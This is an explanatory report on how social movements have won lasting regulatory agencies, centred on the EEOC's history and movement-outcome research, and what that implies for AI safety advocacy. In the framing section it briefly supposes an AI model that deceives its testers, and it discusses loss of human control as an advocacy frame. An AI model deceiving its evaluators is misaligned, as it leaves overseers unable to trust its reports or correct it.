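# How advocacy movements have won lasting regulatory agencies, and what their record implies for AI safety

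## What counts as a lasting regulatory institution

A regulatory agency is a public body with legal powers over private firms. Its officials may write rules, inspect, license, fine or sue, and they continue to do so after press attention fades. Governments have often founded such agencies under pressure from organised citizens, but similar pressure has sometimes produced only statements. Some twenty million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and the Environmental Protection Agency opened that December. In June 1982 the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons, drew one of the largest crowds in American history to Central Park in New York. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following year, but the Senate did not, and the campaign produced no new agency. In November 2023,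 twenty-eight governments and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned about the most capable AI systems but put no duty on the companies building them.

The comparison is loose because nobody measures public alarm on a common scale, and the subjects differ too. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a research review, lists military policy and any policy with a great deal of money or power at stake as very hard for movements to influence. Advanced AI arguably falls into both categories. But subject matter can't fully explain the difference in results, because the American civil rights movement got a weak committee, a weak commission and a commission with real powers at different times, all over the same grievance.

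### What a movement can win

In this report, a social movement means organised groups that mobilise ordinary people over time to change policy or society through protest, lobbying, lawsuits or elections. Amenta and colleagues use a similar definition and exclude trade bodies and professional associations, whose members already have political power. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998), an earlier review, cites the political scientist Sidney Tarrow, who defines a movement as challenging powerholders "in the name of a disadvantaged population".

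Advocacy groups may win attention, a law, an agency or a change in how firms behave, and any of these can come without the others. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the North Sea. Greenpeace called a boycott, drivers bought their fuel elsewhere, particularly in Germany, and Shell dropped the plan within weeks. Giugni uses the episode to show how hard it is to establish cause even when it looks easy, since a politician may have privately pressured Shell. Either way, Shell's concession covered only one installation, and the boycott did not lead to the appointment of an official responsible for preventing similar disposals.

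The main reason to want an agency is that its benefits continue by default. Amenta and colleagues point out that when a bureaucracy enforces a policy, the benefits last until someone acts to stop them, so opponents have to do the work of changing it. They place one-time symbolic benefits, which officials grant mainly to reassure voters and bystanders, at the other end of the scale. In this reference, a symbolic response is an official act that answers public concern without binding anyone, such as a pledge, a resolution or an office with no powers. By this definition, the freeze resolution and the Bletchley Declaration are both symbolic responses, whatever their signatories intended. Theories of symbolic politics, which deal with intentions, are covered later.

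### Four stages of policy

Researchers commonly divide policymaking into four stages. During agenda setting, officials take up a problem. During the content stage, drafters and committees decide what the bill would do. Passage is the vote. Implementation is everything officials do, or fail to do, once the law is in force.

Success at one stage does not carry over to the next, partly because different people decide. A march can put a subject in front of a committee chair, but the chair's staff write the clauses, a floor majority votes on them, and administrators and judges settle what they mean. Movements seem to matter most at the agenda stage, as the next section discusses. The stages also require different skills. The Townsend Plan, a campaign for old-age pensions, quickly gained almost a million members in 1934, but Amenta and colleagues recount that it could not present coherent testimony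 to Congress. It had recruited people with a promise of $200 a month, and opponents used that figure to turn the public against the bill the campaign sponsored, which offered much less.

Sponsors who are short of votes can also win them by bargaining away parts of the bill, and the movement then gets its law without the useful provisions.

### A five-part test

This report uses its own working test, given below, to decide whether a movement has won a lasting regulatory institution. The test does not come from a published study.

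1. Legal authority: a law gives the body jurisdiction over certain firms and sets out what those firms must do.
2. Power to enforce: its officials can compel a firm that says no, by an order, a fine, a refused licence or a lawsuit.
3. Its own staff and money, as opposed to people and offices on loan.
4. Use: the officials have turned those powers on a firm that resisted.
5. Survival: the body has come through a government hostile to it and still does its work.

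Anyone can check the first three criteria from statutes and budgets. The fourth requires a record of cases and the fifth requires years of operation, so a new agency can't pass the whole test. The pass marks are matters of judgement, particularly for money and survival.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the American law against job discrimination, is a good case for this test because Congress created it with weak powers and strengthened them eight years later. It oversees employers in general, while most regulators oversee a single industry.

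| Part of the test | 1965 | After 1972 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Partial | Pass | Pass |
| Power to enforce | Fail | Pass, through the courts | Pass, through the courts |
| Own staff and money | Fail | Pass, with a huge backlog | Shrinking |
| Use against resisting firms | Fail | Pass | Pass, in fewer cases |
| Survival | Too early to say | Pass under Reagan, with one retreat | In doubt |

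### The commission before it could sue

In 1941, under pressure from the labour and civil rights leader A. Philip Randolph, President Franklin Roosevelt set up a forerunner of the commission, the Committee on Fair Employment Practice, to investigate discrimination in federal jobs and defence contracts. The committee relied on an executive order for its authority, its critics in Congress thought it intruded on their powers, and it had ceased to exist by the end of 1946.

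States did better, and by the early 1960s a number of them had commissions that could issue binding orders. In 1963 House Democrats proposed a federal commission on the same lines. *The EEOC's Identity Crisis* (Stemler and Prenkert, 2026) traces how the proposal shrank. Southern Democrats opposed the civil rights bill, so its sponsors needed Republican votes. In return for their support, Republicans had the power to issue orders removed and curtailed the commission's ability to write binding rules and to sue on behalf of victims. Democrats had held the White House for all but eight of the previous thirty years, and Republicans had grounds to fear that a strong commission would become a partisan tool. Two of them wrote that the National Labor Relations Board, the model for the proposal, had "one of the sorriest records of all the Federal agencies for political involvement". The Civil Rights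 Act of 1964 gave the new commission the power to investigate and then to use "informal methods of conference, conciliation, and persuasion".

The EEOC opened in July 1965 in rooms that, according to Occhialino and Vail, belonged to the Department of Commerce. The agency's *1965*, a chapter of its own history, puts the staff at about 100, mostly on loan from other agencies. The staff expected 2,000 complaints in the first year and received 8,852. In 1967 the chair, Stephen Shulman, described the commission as "out to kill an elephant with a fly gun". According to Stemler and Prenkert, the staff received some 15,000 complaints in fiscal 1968 and resolved 513. The law let workers sue for themselves, but in its first four years only four workers won contested cases without the Attorney General representing them.

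Civil rights groups kept working to strengthen the law after it passed. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the movement's main litigating body, filed most of the nearly 1,000 complaints waiting when the commission opened. The Fund's director, Jack Greenberg, reasoned that the best way to get the law amended was to show that it didn't work. Women's groups also organised around the commission's failings. About a third of first-year complaints concerned sex discrimination, but officials regarded the ban on it as a "fluke" in the statute and tried to ignore it. According to *How "Sex" Got Into Title VII*, that neglect stimulated the founding of the National Organization for Women, which later published *and Justice for ALL* (Scott and Komisar, 1971) on federal agencies' failure to enforce women's rights at work.

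The commission achieved more with its small powers than the test would predict. Its staff read the statute creatively, as one of them later admitted, and made some 60,000 employers report the race and sex of their workers. The reports showed disparities too wide to be accidental. In 1966 the commission advised that any hiring test that disproportionately excluded a protected group had to relate to the job, and in 1971 the Supreme Court adopted that view in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. So a body that fails most of the test can still change the law. It is less clear that this justifies accepting a weak agency and improving it later, because the 1941 committee was also weak and it disappeared.

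### Teeth, and two hostile governments

Congress strengthened the commission in 1972, on the fourth attempt by the count in the EEOC's *Milestones*. In its report, the committee described the need to "correct the defects in its own legislation". According to the EEOC's *The 1970s*, hearings had persuaded Congress that conciliation and voluntary compliance were inadequate. The commission could now sue private employers and unions, and the law's threshold fell from 25 workers to 15. The commission still could not issue binding orders, a power its own chair, William H. Brown, had testified against, reportedly because the commissioners saw themselves as advocates for victims and not as judges. The movement's complaints supplied much of the evidence that the old scheme had failed, but that does not prove they decided the outcome, and Giugni's warning about cause applies here too.

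In 1973 the commission brought charges against General Motors, General Electric and Ford, although the Departments of Labor and Defense had cleared the companies' employment practices. General Electric settled for $29.4 million. The General Motors case ran into the 1980s, when the commission, chaired by Reagan appointee Clarence Thomas, voted unanimously for a settlement with numerical goals for hiring and promotion, even though the Reagan administration fiercely opposed such goals. Reagan's appointees also could not get the votes to repeal the commission's main guidelines. The commission did give way once, in 1983, when its members voted to file a brief against the Justice Department's position in a case about Black police officers in New Orleans, then reversed themselves under pressure.

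The EEOC has met the test for staff and money, but never comfortably. Its backlog reached 94,700 charges by 1977. It had 3,390 staff at the end of fiscal 1980, according to its own records, and 2,027 in 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute, which continues the same series. AFGE, a union of federal employees, gives a lower count of 1,814 for the end of fiscal 2025 and reports a $20 million budget cut for 2026, the largest in the agency's history.

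A much harder test began in January 2025, when President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners before their terms were up, which no president had done before. Stemler and Prenkert explain that earlier presidents of both parties had held back only by convention, since the 1964 Act does not mention removal. The commission then moved to drop at least seven suits over sexual orientation and gender identity. In September 2025 it ordered staff to close every complaint based solely on disparate impact, meaning a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than others. One of the fired commissioners, Jocelyn Samuels, sued but dropped her case in July 2026, as Olson and Savage (2026) reported in *Ex-civil rights agency commissioner fired by Trump drops lawsuit*. A week earlier, the Supreme Court had struck down the job protection of Federal Trade Commission members. The Congressional Research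 Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer give such protection to commissions of this kind.

Yet the commission is open and still takes employers to court. The law firm Littler (2026) counts about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year to September 2026, plus at least a dozen actions to enforce subpoenas, and describes a general trend towards fewer filings. Whether the commission counts as having survived depends on whether it is enough that the body and its powers remain, since much of the policy it built up since the 1960s is gone.

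### Lasting is not the same as good

An agency can pass all five parts of the test and still be mistaken, slow or obstructive. The commission's first officials brushed aside a third of their caseload, and in 1977 its backlog kept both workers and the employers they had accused waiting. People also disagree about the work it does well. Its leaders now propose to end the workforce reports, which they call a burden on business. Olson and Savage write that conservative critics think the data encourage officials to see discrimination behind any imbalance. Supporters answer that the reports reveal patterns and help set priorities. The commission used its legal powers to obtain hiring goals at General Motors and now uses them in a campaign against diversity programmes, so both political camps have had reason to regret that it has lasted. People who think an AI regulator is premature object largely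 to its durability, because an error in the founding law would be hard to undo.

### The AI safety community

The AI safety community means the researchers, advocacy groups, funders and company staff whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. The term excludes people who campaign mainly about AI's effects on jobs, copyright or discrimination, though they are sometimes allies. Only part of the community is a social movement in the sense above. PauseAI, which holds street protests for a halt to building more powerful systems, fits easily. A wealthy foundation or a researcher employed by a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) does not, because neither clearly lacks access to power. Members also disagree about regulation. Some want a licensing agency, others would settle for disclosure rules, and some distrust any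 regulator that the companies help to design. Most research on movements is about labour, civil rights and feminism, which had mass memberships and, in the EEOC's case, thousands of people with a complaint to file. The AI safety community has few members of that kind, so lessons from those movements may apply to it only in part.

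## How much movements change policy, and at which stage

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson tried to measure how often movements get what they want. He drew 53 organisations at random from the hundreds that had campaigned in the United States between 1800 and 1945. The random draw matters because most later researchers have picked well-known movements.

Gamson scored each group on acceptance, or whether its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate representative of its constituents, and on new advantages, or whether those constituents gained something during the campaign or in its aftermath. By Fuller's account, 49 per cent of the groups won most or all of the advantages they sought. Officials may grant the benefits without accepting the group, or they may give the group a seat and nothing else, which Gamson called co-optation. An AI safety organisation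 that sat on an advisory panel for years while no law passed would be an example of co-optation.

According to Giugni's summary, the most successful groups had a single demand, a bureaucratic and centralised organisation, no factions, and rewards that only members could get. Groups that used disruption, including violence, also did better, while groups that suffered violence did worse. Steedly and Foley (1979) reanalysed the same 53 groups in *The success of protest groups*. They found that groups with many strong alliances tended to win and that groups threatening to replace or destroy an established body usually lost. Violence added little to their predictions. This suggests that a campaign to license frontier developers has better prospects than a campaign to close them, though 53 groups from before 1946 are weak evidence.

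The sociologist Jack Goldstone also reanalysed Gamson's data, in 1980, and found that neither organisation nor tactics made any difference, and that the timing of success depended on nationwide crises. If he is right, advocates might as well wait for a crisis instead of building the disciplined organisation that Gamson's results favour. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who studied poor people's movements, argued that building a strong organisation actually hurts. They thought that disruption won concessions but that officials usually withdrew them once the turmoil subsided, which is discouraging for advocates who want a lasting institution.

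Scholars still disagree about whether disruption helps movements. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 120 academics rated what makes movements succeed and ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption first among tactical factors. Some 69 per cent thought disruption worked for causes with high public awareness and support, such as climate change. These are informed opinions rather than measured effects, and they don't carry over to a cause on which most people are still undecided.

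### Why "success" is a poor measure

Judging a group by its stated goal works for suffrage or for banning alcohol, where the goal is one law, but it works badly for the Townsend Plan's pension campaign. Congress never adopted the plan, so by that measure the campaign failed. Yet Roosevelt's government enacted Social Security in 1935, and *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* (Suh, 2012) counts it as a benefit that the movement ultimately provided.

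The opposite mistake is to credit a movement with every gain its people received. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians all benefited from the Labor Department's affirmative action rules, although their organisations had hardly asked for this. White ethnic groups did ask but gained nothing because of how officials perceived them. Giugni adds that members of a movement often disagree about its goals, as people in the AI safety community do about regulation, so some may see a law as a victory and others as a distraction.

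Researchers therefore now ask instead whether a benefit would have appeared without the movement. This is a better question, but it can't be tested directly because nobody can observe 1935 without the Townsend clubs. Amenta and colleagues suggest that a historian would have to show that the movement changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes of the legislators who decided it, or the speed and manner of its implementation. Advocacy groups rarely offer such evidence when they claim victory.

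### Forty-five articles

Amenta and colleagues also reviewed the 45 articles on movements' political effects that four leading sociology journals and the specialist journal *Mobilization* published from 2001 to 2009. The articles examined 54 movements or organisations. The movement had a strong effect on what it was trying to change in 18 cases, a moderate effect in 20, a weak effect in 12 and no effect in three. In the remaining case, the Ku Klux Klan's activity hurt its own side in elections. The reviewers graded the effects themselves where the original researchers had not, so the line between moderate and weak is partly a matter of their judgement.

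| Movement | Cases | Strong or moderate effect | Weak, no or negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, Black civil rights and feminism | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| Environment | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Antiwar | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All others | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| Total | 54 | 38 | 16 |

The three largest movements had a weak effect or none in 3 of 24 cases, compared with 13 of 30 for all the others, including the Klan. The AI safety community campaigns about a technology and has no mass membership, so the environmental and antiwar movements are probably its closest comparisons. Their eight cases are too few for a forecast, but weak or no effects were much more common among them than in the full set.

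In 47 of the 50 cases with a positive effect, the size of the effect depended on another factor. The most common was which party held power (18 cases), followed by the mix of tactics (11) and the stage of the legislative process (6).

### Political mediation

In this pattern, called political mediation, a movement's effect depends on its political setting, such as who holds office and what they need. Protesters do not make the decisions, and many other people are pressing the officials who do. A movement needs a fairly large number of committed people and claims that outsiders find plausible, but these only get it noticed. Officials help when they see a benefit for themselves, such as a new bloc of voters, higher standing with the public or more support for their bureau's mission. They also respond when a movement can take away something they value, and Amenta and colleagues remark that politicians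 worry far more about being voted out than about protesters occupying their offices.

How hard a movement has to push therefore depends on who is in charge. If the government is friendly and the civil servants in the field are professional and sympathetic, a modest protest may be enough. Otherwise, the movement needs a way to punish officials, usually at an election. For example, the Townsend Plan's influence rose and fell over the years, though its message barely changed.

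A sweeping national policy change in the United States probably needs five things at once: a favourable party in power, an issue already on the agenda, a large and well-organised movement, claims that elites and the public find credible, and a believable threat to punish opponents and promise to reward friends. A later study by Giugni adds a sixth, public opinion on the movement's side. Smaller gains, such as getting an issue discussed or extending an existing policy, need few of these. AI advocates should therefore find it easier to add duties to an existing office than to found a regulator.

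A message that helps a group recruit can hurt it later. The Klan recruited members with an us-against-them message that then put off voters. The Townsend Plan's demand for $200 a month did similar damage, and its organisers often clashed with its understaffed lobbyists and electoral strategists. An AI group that recruits members to demand a total halt could face the same trouble when a committee chair asks it to endorse a reporting rule.

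People join movements when they feel threatened, often because hostile people hold power. *Signals or Mixed Signals*, by Cornwall, King and colleagues, compared what led state suffrage organisations to form with what led a suffrage bill to pass one house of the legislature. In Amenta and colleagues' account of this work, suffragists had no effect in the states where they had organised, because conditions there helped them recruit members but not persuade legislators. Rising membership may therefore be a poor guide to whether a law will pass.

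A movement's size does not guarantee success either. Activists often quote Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's "3.5 per cent rule", which holds that a movement is certain to win once it actively involves that share of the population, about twelve million people in the United States. According to Resilience's *What determines the success of movements today?* (2023), Chenoweth says the figure describes past campaigns and does not predict future ones. Most of those campaigns also aimed to bring down a government or drive out an occupier, which is very different from persuading a legislature to create a regulator.

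### Easier to win a hearing than a law

Most of the stage-by-stage evidence comes from women's rights and the environment. *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time* (King, Cornwall and Dahlin, 2005) examined suffrage bills in the American states and proposed a "legislative logic", in which each step towards a law has stricter rules and matters more than the one before. A single sympathetic member can introduce a bill at little risk, but passing it takes a majority, and a legislator who voices support early may withdraw it when the vote will have consequences. Movements also run out of money and people as the requirements mount. The suffragists got legislators to take up the issue, but differences in their tactics and organisation mattered less once a bill came to a vote.

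The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution, followed a similar course. Congress sent it to the states in 1972, and 22 ratified it within a year. It stalled at 35, three short of ratification, and the deadline expired in June 1982. *Where and How Do Movements Matter?* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2006) reports that the sociologists Sarah Soule and Brayden King, who followed the amendment through the state legislatures, found that the women's movement had a significant effect on what legislatures took up and a minimal one on what they passed. A more recent study by Strickland, described in ICPSR's *A unique look at why the Equal Rights Amendment failed* (2026), fits that account. It compared lobbying, public opinion and the characteristics of legislators. Lobbying had some connection with how Republicans voted, but shifts in opinion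 and the make-up of the legislatures seemed to matter most. Strickland thought the amendment might have passed if the legislatures had had more Democrats, women and non-white members.

Johnson and colleagues then ran their own test on the environmental movement. For each year from 1961 to 1990, they counted congressional hearings on the environment and environmental laws passed. They compared these counts with 482 movement events covered by the *New York Times* and the number of national environmental organisations active at the time (608 over the whole period), controlling for public opinion, press attention, pollution, elections and party control.

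The more organisations there were, the more hearings Congress held, even after the researchers allowed for the previous year's hearings. The researchers found no such direct effect on laws. However, more hearings in one year went with more laws in the next, so the movement may have influenced legislation by getting Congress to pay attention. A high level of protest combined with a high level of insider work, such as lawsuits, press conferences and distributing information, did go with more laws directly. Protest seemed to do more for legislation when Democrats, the movement's usual allies, were out of power. The researchers could not tell whether this was because protest works better against opponents or because it backfires on allies.

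Johnson and colleagues had only thirty yearly observations to test many explanations, and they used newspaper data, which covers marches more readily than quiet lobbying. Susan Olzak and Soule found that institutional activity by environmentalists raised the number of hearings, while protest had no direct effect on the passage of laws. Their agreement with Johnson and colleagues adds less support than it might, because they studied the same thirty years and had helped assemble the same newspaper data.

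Jon Agnone, one of Johnson's co-authors, had earlier reported a seemingly different result. In the University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004), he said that each protest in a given year raised the number of pro-environment bills passed by about 2.2 per cent, so that twenty protests went with about 44 per cent more. Elections mattered far more than any single protest. An environmental bill was 75 per cent more likely to pass when Democrats controlled both houses, and more than 200 per cent more likely in a congressional election year. The two results may be compatible, because protest also went with more laws in the 2006 study until the researchers accounted for the previous year's hearings.

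*Environmental Movements*, Johnson's summary of his own research, reports that the size of the movement had strong effects on hearings but no significant direct effect on laws. Variety in the issues groups worked on and the tactics they used was correlated with more of both. If that holds for AI, a donor who funds a tenth policy institute resembling the other nine may get more hearings but no more laws. Funding a mixture of protest groups, litigators and lobbyists might do better, although here too the evidence is a correlation within one movement.

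### The sceptics

Some scholars doubt that movements matter much. Theda Skocpol, who studies civic organisations, regards movements other than labour as weak compared with other political actors and institutions. Giugni came to a similar view in his later work. Paul Burstein argues that representatives vote with the majority to keep their seats, so the law follows changes in public opinion, and movements active at the time get the credit. He still gave movements a role in his study of American equal employment law, the history that produced the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. He concluded that social change altered public opinion, the civil rights and women's movements gave that opinion shape, and political leaders turned it into policy.

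The best evidence for the sceptics is a 1999 study by Soule and others, covering 1956 to 1979. As Suh recounts, they found that the apparent link between the women's movement and increased support for women's issues in Congress was spurious. More women had gone out to work, which had both strengthened the movement and improved women's position. Something similar could easily happen with AI. If the technology visibly harms people, membership of AI safety groups and support for regulation would both go up, and the groups would look more influential than they were.

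Burstein and April Linton pooled the published studies in 2002, and later scholars describe the result differently. Johnson and colleagues call the evidence on organisations and legislation decidedly mixed, but they also report that allowing for public opinion does not shrink the organisations' influence. *Institutionalized Pluralism* reports that interest organisations had a substantial impact in most studies, especially when they spoke for widely held views. In *The Impact of Advocacy on Congressional Action* (2014), Burstein explains that people assume advocacy works because organisations control resources that politicians want, have members who care intensely while the public is mostly indifferent, and can shape the information that politicians see.

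Even if Burstein is right, a movement could still matter by changing public opinion. *The Cultural Impacts of Social Movements* (Amenta and Polletta, 2019) reviews the evidence on this, which is mixed. White Southerners were more supportive of the civil rights sit-ins in counties where sit-ins had taken place. Occupy, the 2011 protest against inequality, did not change opinion. Environmentalists and their opponents cancelled out each other's effects on opinion about climate change, and the campaign for a nuclear freeze left the public with a more negative view of the campaigners or their issue. The freeze campaign is an uncomfortable precedent for a pause in AI, since it too asked governments to stop building a dangerous technology during a race with a rival.

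Skocpol also argues that, because Congress represents districts, an organisation needs members in many places, which newer groups with a Washington office and members in name only often lack. Much of the AI safety community fits this description. But so did many of the environmental organisations whose numbers best predicted hearings, so professional groups can evidently get attention. Her argument concerns long-term influence, which hearings do not measure. Part of the disagreement between believers and sceptics arises because a movement that reliably wins hearings but rarely wins votes looks more powerful to researchers who study agendas than to those who study laws.

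### What researchers leave out

Researchers have mostly studied a few famous movements. Of the 54 cases that Amenta and colleagues counted, 31 came from labour, Black civil rights, feminism, nativism and environmentalism, including 22 from civil rights and feminism alone, although the United States had about 34 major families of movements in the twentieth century. Groups that collapse early leave few papers and little press coverage, so failed campaigns are the hardest to study. Newspapers favour events that are large, nearby or confrontational, so protest counts based on their coverage tend to miss the rest. Johnson and colleagues point out that most recent studies also look at periods of exceptionally high activity, and that some drop a case once the movement has won. Journals also favour articles that find an effect.

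Most of these habits make movements look stronger than they are. But relying on newspapers may lead researchers to underrate lobbyists, because newspapers overlook insider work.

The choice of outcomes is a bigger gap for anyone trying to learn how regulators are founded. Forty of the 54 cases concerned a single policy, ten concerned several, three dealt with structural change such as voting rights, and one dealt with elections. Agencies have no category of their own, and a simple count of laws gives a minor amendment the same weight as a statute that sets up an inspectorate. Johnson and colleagues did not examine what the environmental laws contained. Yet it was at the content stage that the employment commission lost its power to issue orders, and that loss would not show up in a count of laws.

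Research on implementation is also scarce. Kenneth Andrews's work on the civil rights movement in Mississippi is an exception. He found that the movement was better at getting policies carried out where it had several organisations, varied leaders, informal ties and money that came largely from its own members. The last condition is a problem for the AI safety community, because foundations pay for much of its work.

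### Is AI one of the hard issues?

Amenta and colleagues count four kinds of issue as very hard for movements to influence: military matters, high-stakes policies, issues tied to a country's main political divisions, and issues on which public opinion is very strong. Movements are likely to meet powerful opponents inside and outside government on all four. Giugni found that the antiwar movement had no influence on military spending, and Doug McAdam and Yang Su concluded that protesters against the Vietnam War could not threaten elites and persuade the public at the same time. Other researchers, however, have found that peace movements had some influence. Suh cites a comparison showing that American environmentalists gained both access to policymaking and the policies they wanted, while American anti-nuclear campaigners gained neither.

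The high stakes of advanced AI are an obstacle for the AI safety movement, and so is its military importance, which grows whenever officials treat a lead in AI as a matter of national security. Political divisions and public opinion are less clear obstacles. AI does not yet divide Americans along old lines of party, race and religion as abortion does, though a prominent fight over a bill could change that. Strong public opinion obstructs a movement mainly when it opposes the movement, and many people's views on how to regulate AI are probably still unsettled enough to change.

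How much a movement can change policy also depends on the proposal. A duty to report accidents puts little of a company's income at risk, while a power to refuse permission to train a model could threaten most of it. Companies would have far more reason to fight that power, and public pressure would probably count for less.

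## How the danger is described

Advocates have to persuade people that something is wrong before they can propose a licence or a reporting duty, and they can usually describe the problem in more than one way. They can describe the same AI model as a threat to human survival, a badly made product or a means of cutting wages, and each description makes a different law look sensible. Sociologists use the word "frame" for the way advocates describe a problem, its cause and its remedy.

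### What a frame has to do

Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, say advocates have three tasks. They must identify the problem and who is to blame for it, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to act themselves. The choice of whom or what to blame tends to limit which remedies seem reasonable, so disagreements over causes easily become disagreements over policy. Peace groups in the 1980s agreed that nuclear war was the danger but disagreed over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or the superpowers.

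A frame persuades partly because it is credible. People look for evidence and for speakers with some standing, so the disarmament campaign had former insiders such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg speak to crowds and reporters. People may also notice when a group's conduct contradicts its claims. The AI safety community can call on senior scientists and the heads of frontier developers, but the company heads are building the systems they warn about. In theory this contradiction should weaken the message, although Benford and Snow say researchers have done little to test the effect of inconsistency.

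A frame also has to fit listeners' values, their everyday experience and the stories they already know. Job loss is much closer to most people's experience than loss of control over AI. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said he could "just see a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the interstate.

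Some of this theory is close to circular. Scholars often say that one side won a public argument because its frame was more resonant, when the main evidence of that resonance is that the side won.

### Homeless groups and women jurors

In a 2000 study of 15 homeless people's organisations in eight American cities, Daniel Cress and David Snow examined how organisation, tactics, local politics and framing combined to produce four types of outcome. By Benford and Snow's account, six combinations led to at least one of these outcomes. A well-developed diagnosis or remedy was the most common condition among the six, and no other condition appeared in more than three.

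That is decent evidence that a clear account of the problem helps. It doesn't show how much, and 15 groups dealing with city officials are very different from a national campaign against a rich industry. Causation could also run partly the other way, since a group that officials already take seriously has more reason to work out its proposals.

When American women won the vote in 1920, about three-quarters of the states barred them from juries or in effect kept them off. In *Movement Framing and Discursive Opportunity Structures*, McCammon, Newman and colleagues (2007) used logistic regression, a method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no result, to test which of the arguments made by campaigners for women jurors went with a change in the law. An argument's effect depended on circumstances such as prevailing legal ideas, beliefs about women's role, the opponents' case and whether the country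 was at war.

Holly McCammon's later work, as Amenta and colleagues summarise it, shows that the better campaigns presented women's exclusion from juries as serious and widespread, gave a clear rationale and offered concrete evidence for the policy they wanted. She also compared 15 states in detail. Wisconsin, California and Vermont changed their laws in under ten years, while Colorado, Georgia and Texas took more than thirty. Campaigners in the slow states repeated the same arguments or gave up, while those in the quick states changed their arguments when the old ones failed. If legislators claimed that women did not want to serve, these campaigners ran surveys to show otherwise. When arguments about equal citizenship failed, they argued that mothers and wives would bring a useful perspective to trials.

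For AI, the most useful detail is the evidence that the policy would work. A witness who shows that a model can deceive its testers has given evidence of the problem, but has not shown that a licensing office would catch the deception. Jury service differs from AI regulation in one large way, though, because it cost no industry any money. Opponents of an AI regulator have the money to answer each new argument with one of their own.

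### The $200 pension

A description that suits one audience may be useless with another. Francis Townsend, a California doctor, began describing his pension plan in letters to a Long Beach newspaper in September 1933. Every citizen aged 60 or over would receive $200 a month, provided they retired and spent the money within 30 days. A 2 per cent tax on every transaction would pay for it. The average wage in 1935 was only about $100 a month (DeWitt 2001, *The Townsend Plan's Pension Scheme*).

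This message was very effective at recruiting members. DeWitt counts 2.2 million members in more than 7,000 clubs within two years of the first letters. Surveys in 1935 found that 56 per cent of Americans favoured the plan. The historian Linda Gordon, in History News Network's *Creating the "Senior Citizen" Political Identity*, writes that members could see themselves as serving the nation as well as collecting a pension, because their compulsory spending was supposed to end the Depression. The congressman who introduced the bill presented it as a recovery plan.

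A House committee then calculated that about 12 million people were old enough to qualify, so the pensions would cost $2.4 billion a month, or nearly $29 billion a year. The income of the whole country had been $46 billion in 1933. The sponsors had claimed that Americans made $1,200 billion of taxable transactions a year, but they admitted under questioning that they had made the figure up. Townsend asked for a second hearing and brought an economist, Robert Doane, who told the committee that the tax would raise at most $9.6 billion. By Doane's figures, the rate would have to be between 6 and 14 per cent.

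The $200 figure also counted against the movement's own, more modest bill, but the leaders could hardly drop it after using it to recruit so many people, even though they couldn't defend it to anyone who had done the arithmetic. Gordon notes that most movements moderate their goals over time, whereas Townsend's claims became more utopian, until he was claiming that the plan would end war.

The Townsend Plan's demand for $200 a month may still have helped. Roosevelt's labour secretary recalled him saying that "The Congress can't stand the pressure of the Townsend Plan" unless the government was studying a sound alternative. DeWitt treats this as some evidence that the threat hastened Social Security, and Gordon calls the movement arguably the major force behind its old-age pensions. If so, the extravagant demand helped another bill pass even though the movement's own bill failed. Amenta and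 colleagues conclude that a movement's leaders must change their language when they address lawmakers or leave that job to other organisations. In AI safety, a protest group calling for a halt and a policy institute drafting a reporting rule might both be useful, as long as neither has to defend the other's position.

### Six descriptions of AI

Campaigners describe the danger of AI in at least six ways. The groups in the table are examples, and many organisations use more than one description.

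| Description | Who uses it | Cause | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | PauseAI, the Center for AI Safety, many AI researchers | Companies racing to build systems they can't control | A halt, licences for training, a treaty |
| National security | Politicians worried about China, some AI safety groups | Hostile states and terrorists | Chip export controls, security testing, or faster development |
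| Child safety | Common Sense Media, parents' groups | Chatbots that hold children's attention without safeguards | Age limits, design rules, lawsuits |
| Jobs | Trade unions such as the Teamsters | Employers replacing people to save money | Rules requiring human operators, bargaining rights |
| Corporate power | The AI Now Institute, antitrust campaigners | A few companies' control of the technology | Competition law, limits on mergers |
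| Ordinary product safety | Consumer groups, lawyers for injured users | Firms releasing products without enough testing | Tests before sale, liability for harm |

The best-known use of the first description is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. Leading scientists and company heads signed it, calling on the world to make preventing human extinction by AI a priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement names a danger but blames nobody and proposes no specific remedy. This probably made it easier to sign, but it leaves the statement with only one of the three parts of a complete frame.

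Only the extinction and product-safety descriptions lead naturally to a new agency with powers over frontier developers. The others point to existing bodies, such as courts, competition authorities, labour departments and export-control offices. Advocates who switch to child safety because it is popular may therefore win a good law on chatbots without getting closer to oversight of the most capable models.

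Advocates might instead combine several descriptions of the danger. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht suggested that a description covering more problems can attract more kinds of people, provided the problems plausibly connect. Benford and Snow report that broadening a description in this way also causes fights over ideological purity and turf. Product safety may be the easiest way to link present and future harms, since releasing untested products can cause both.

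### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

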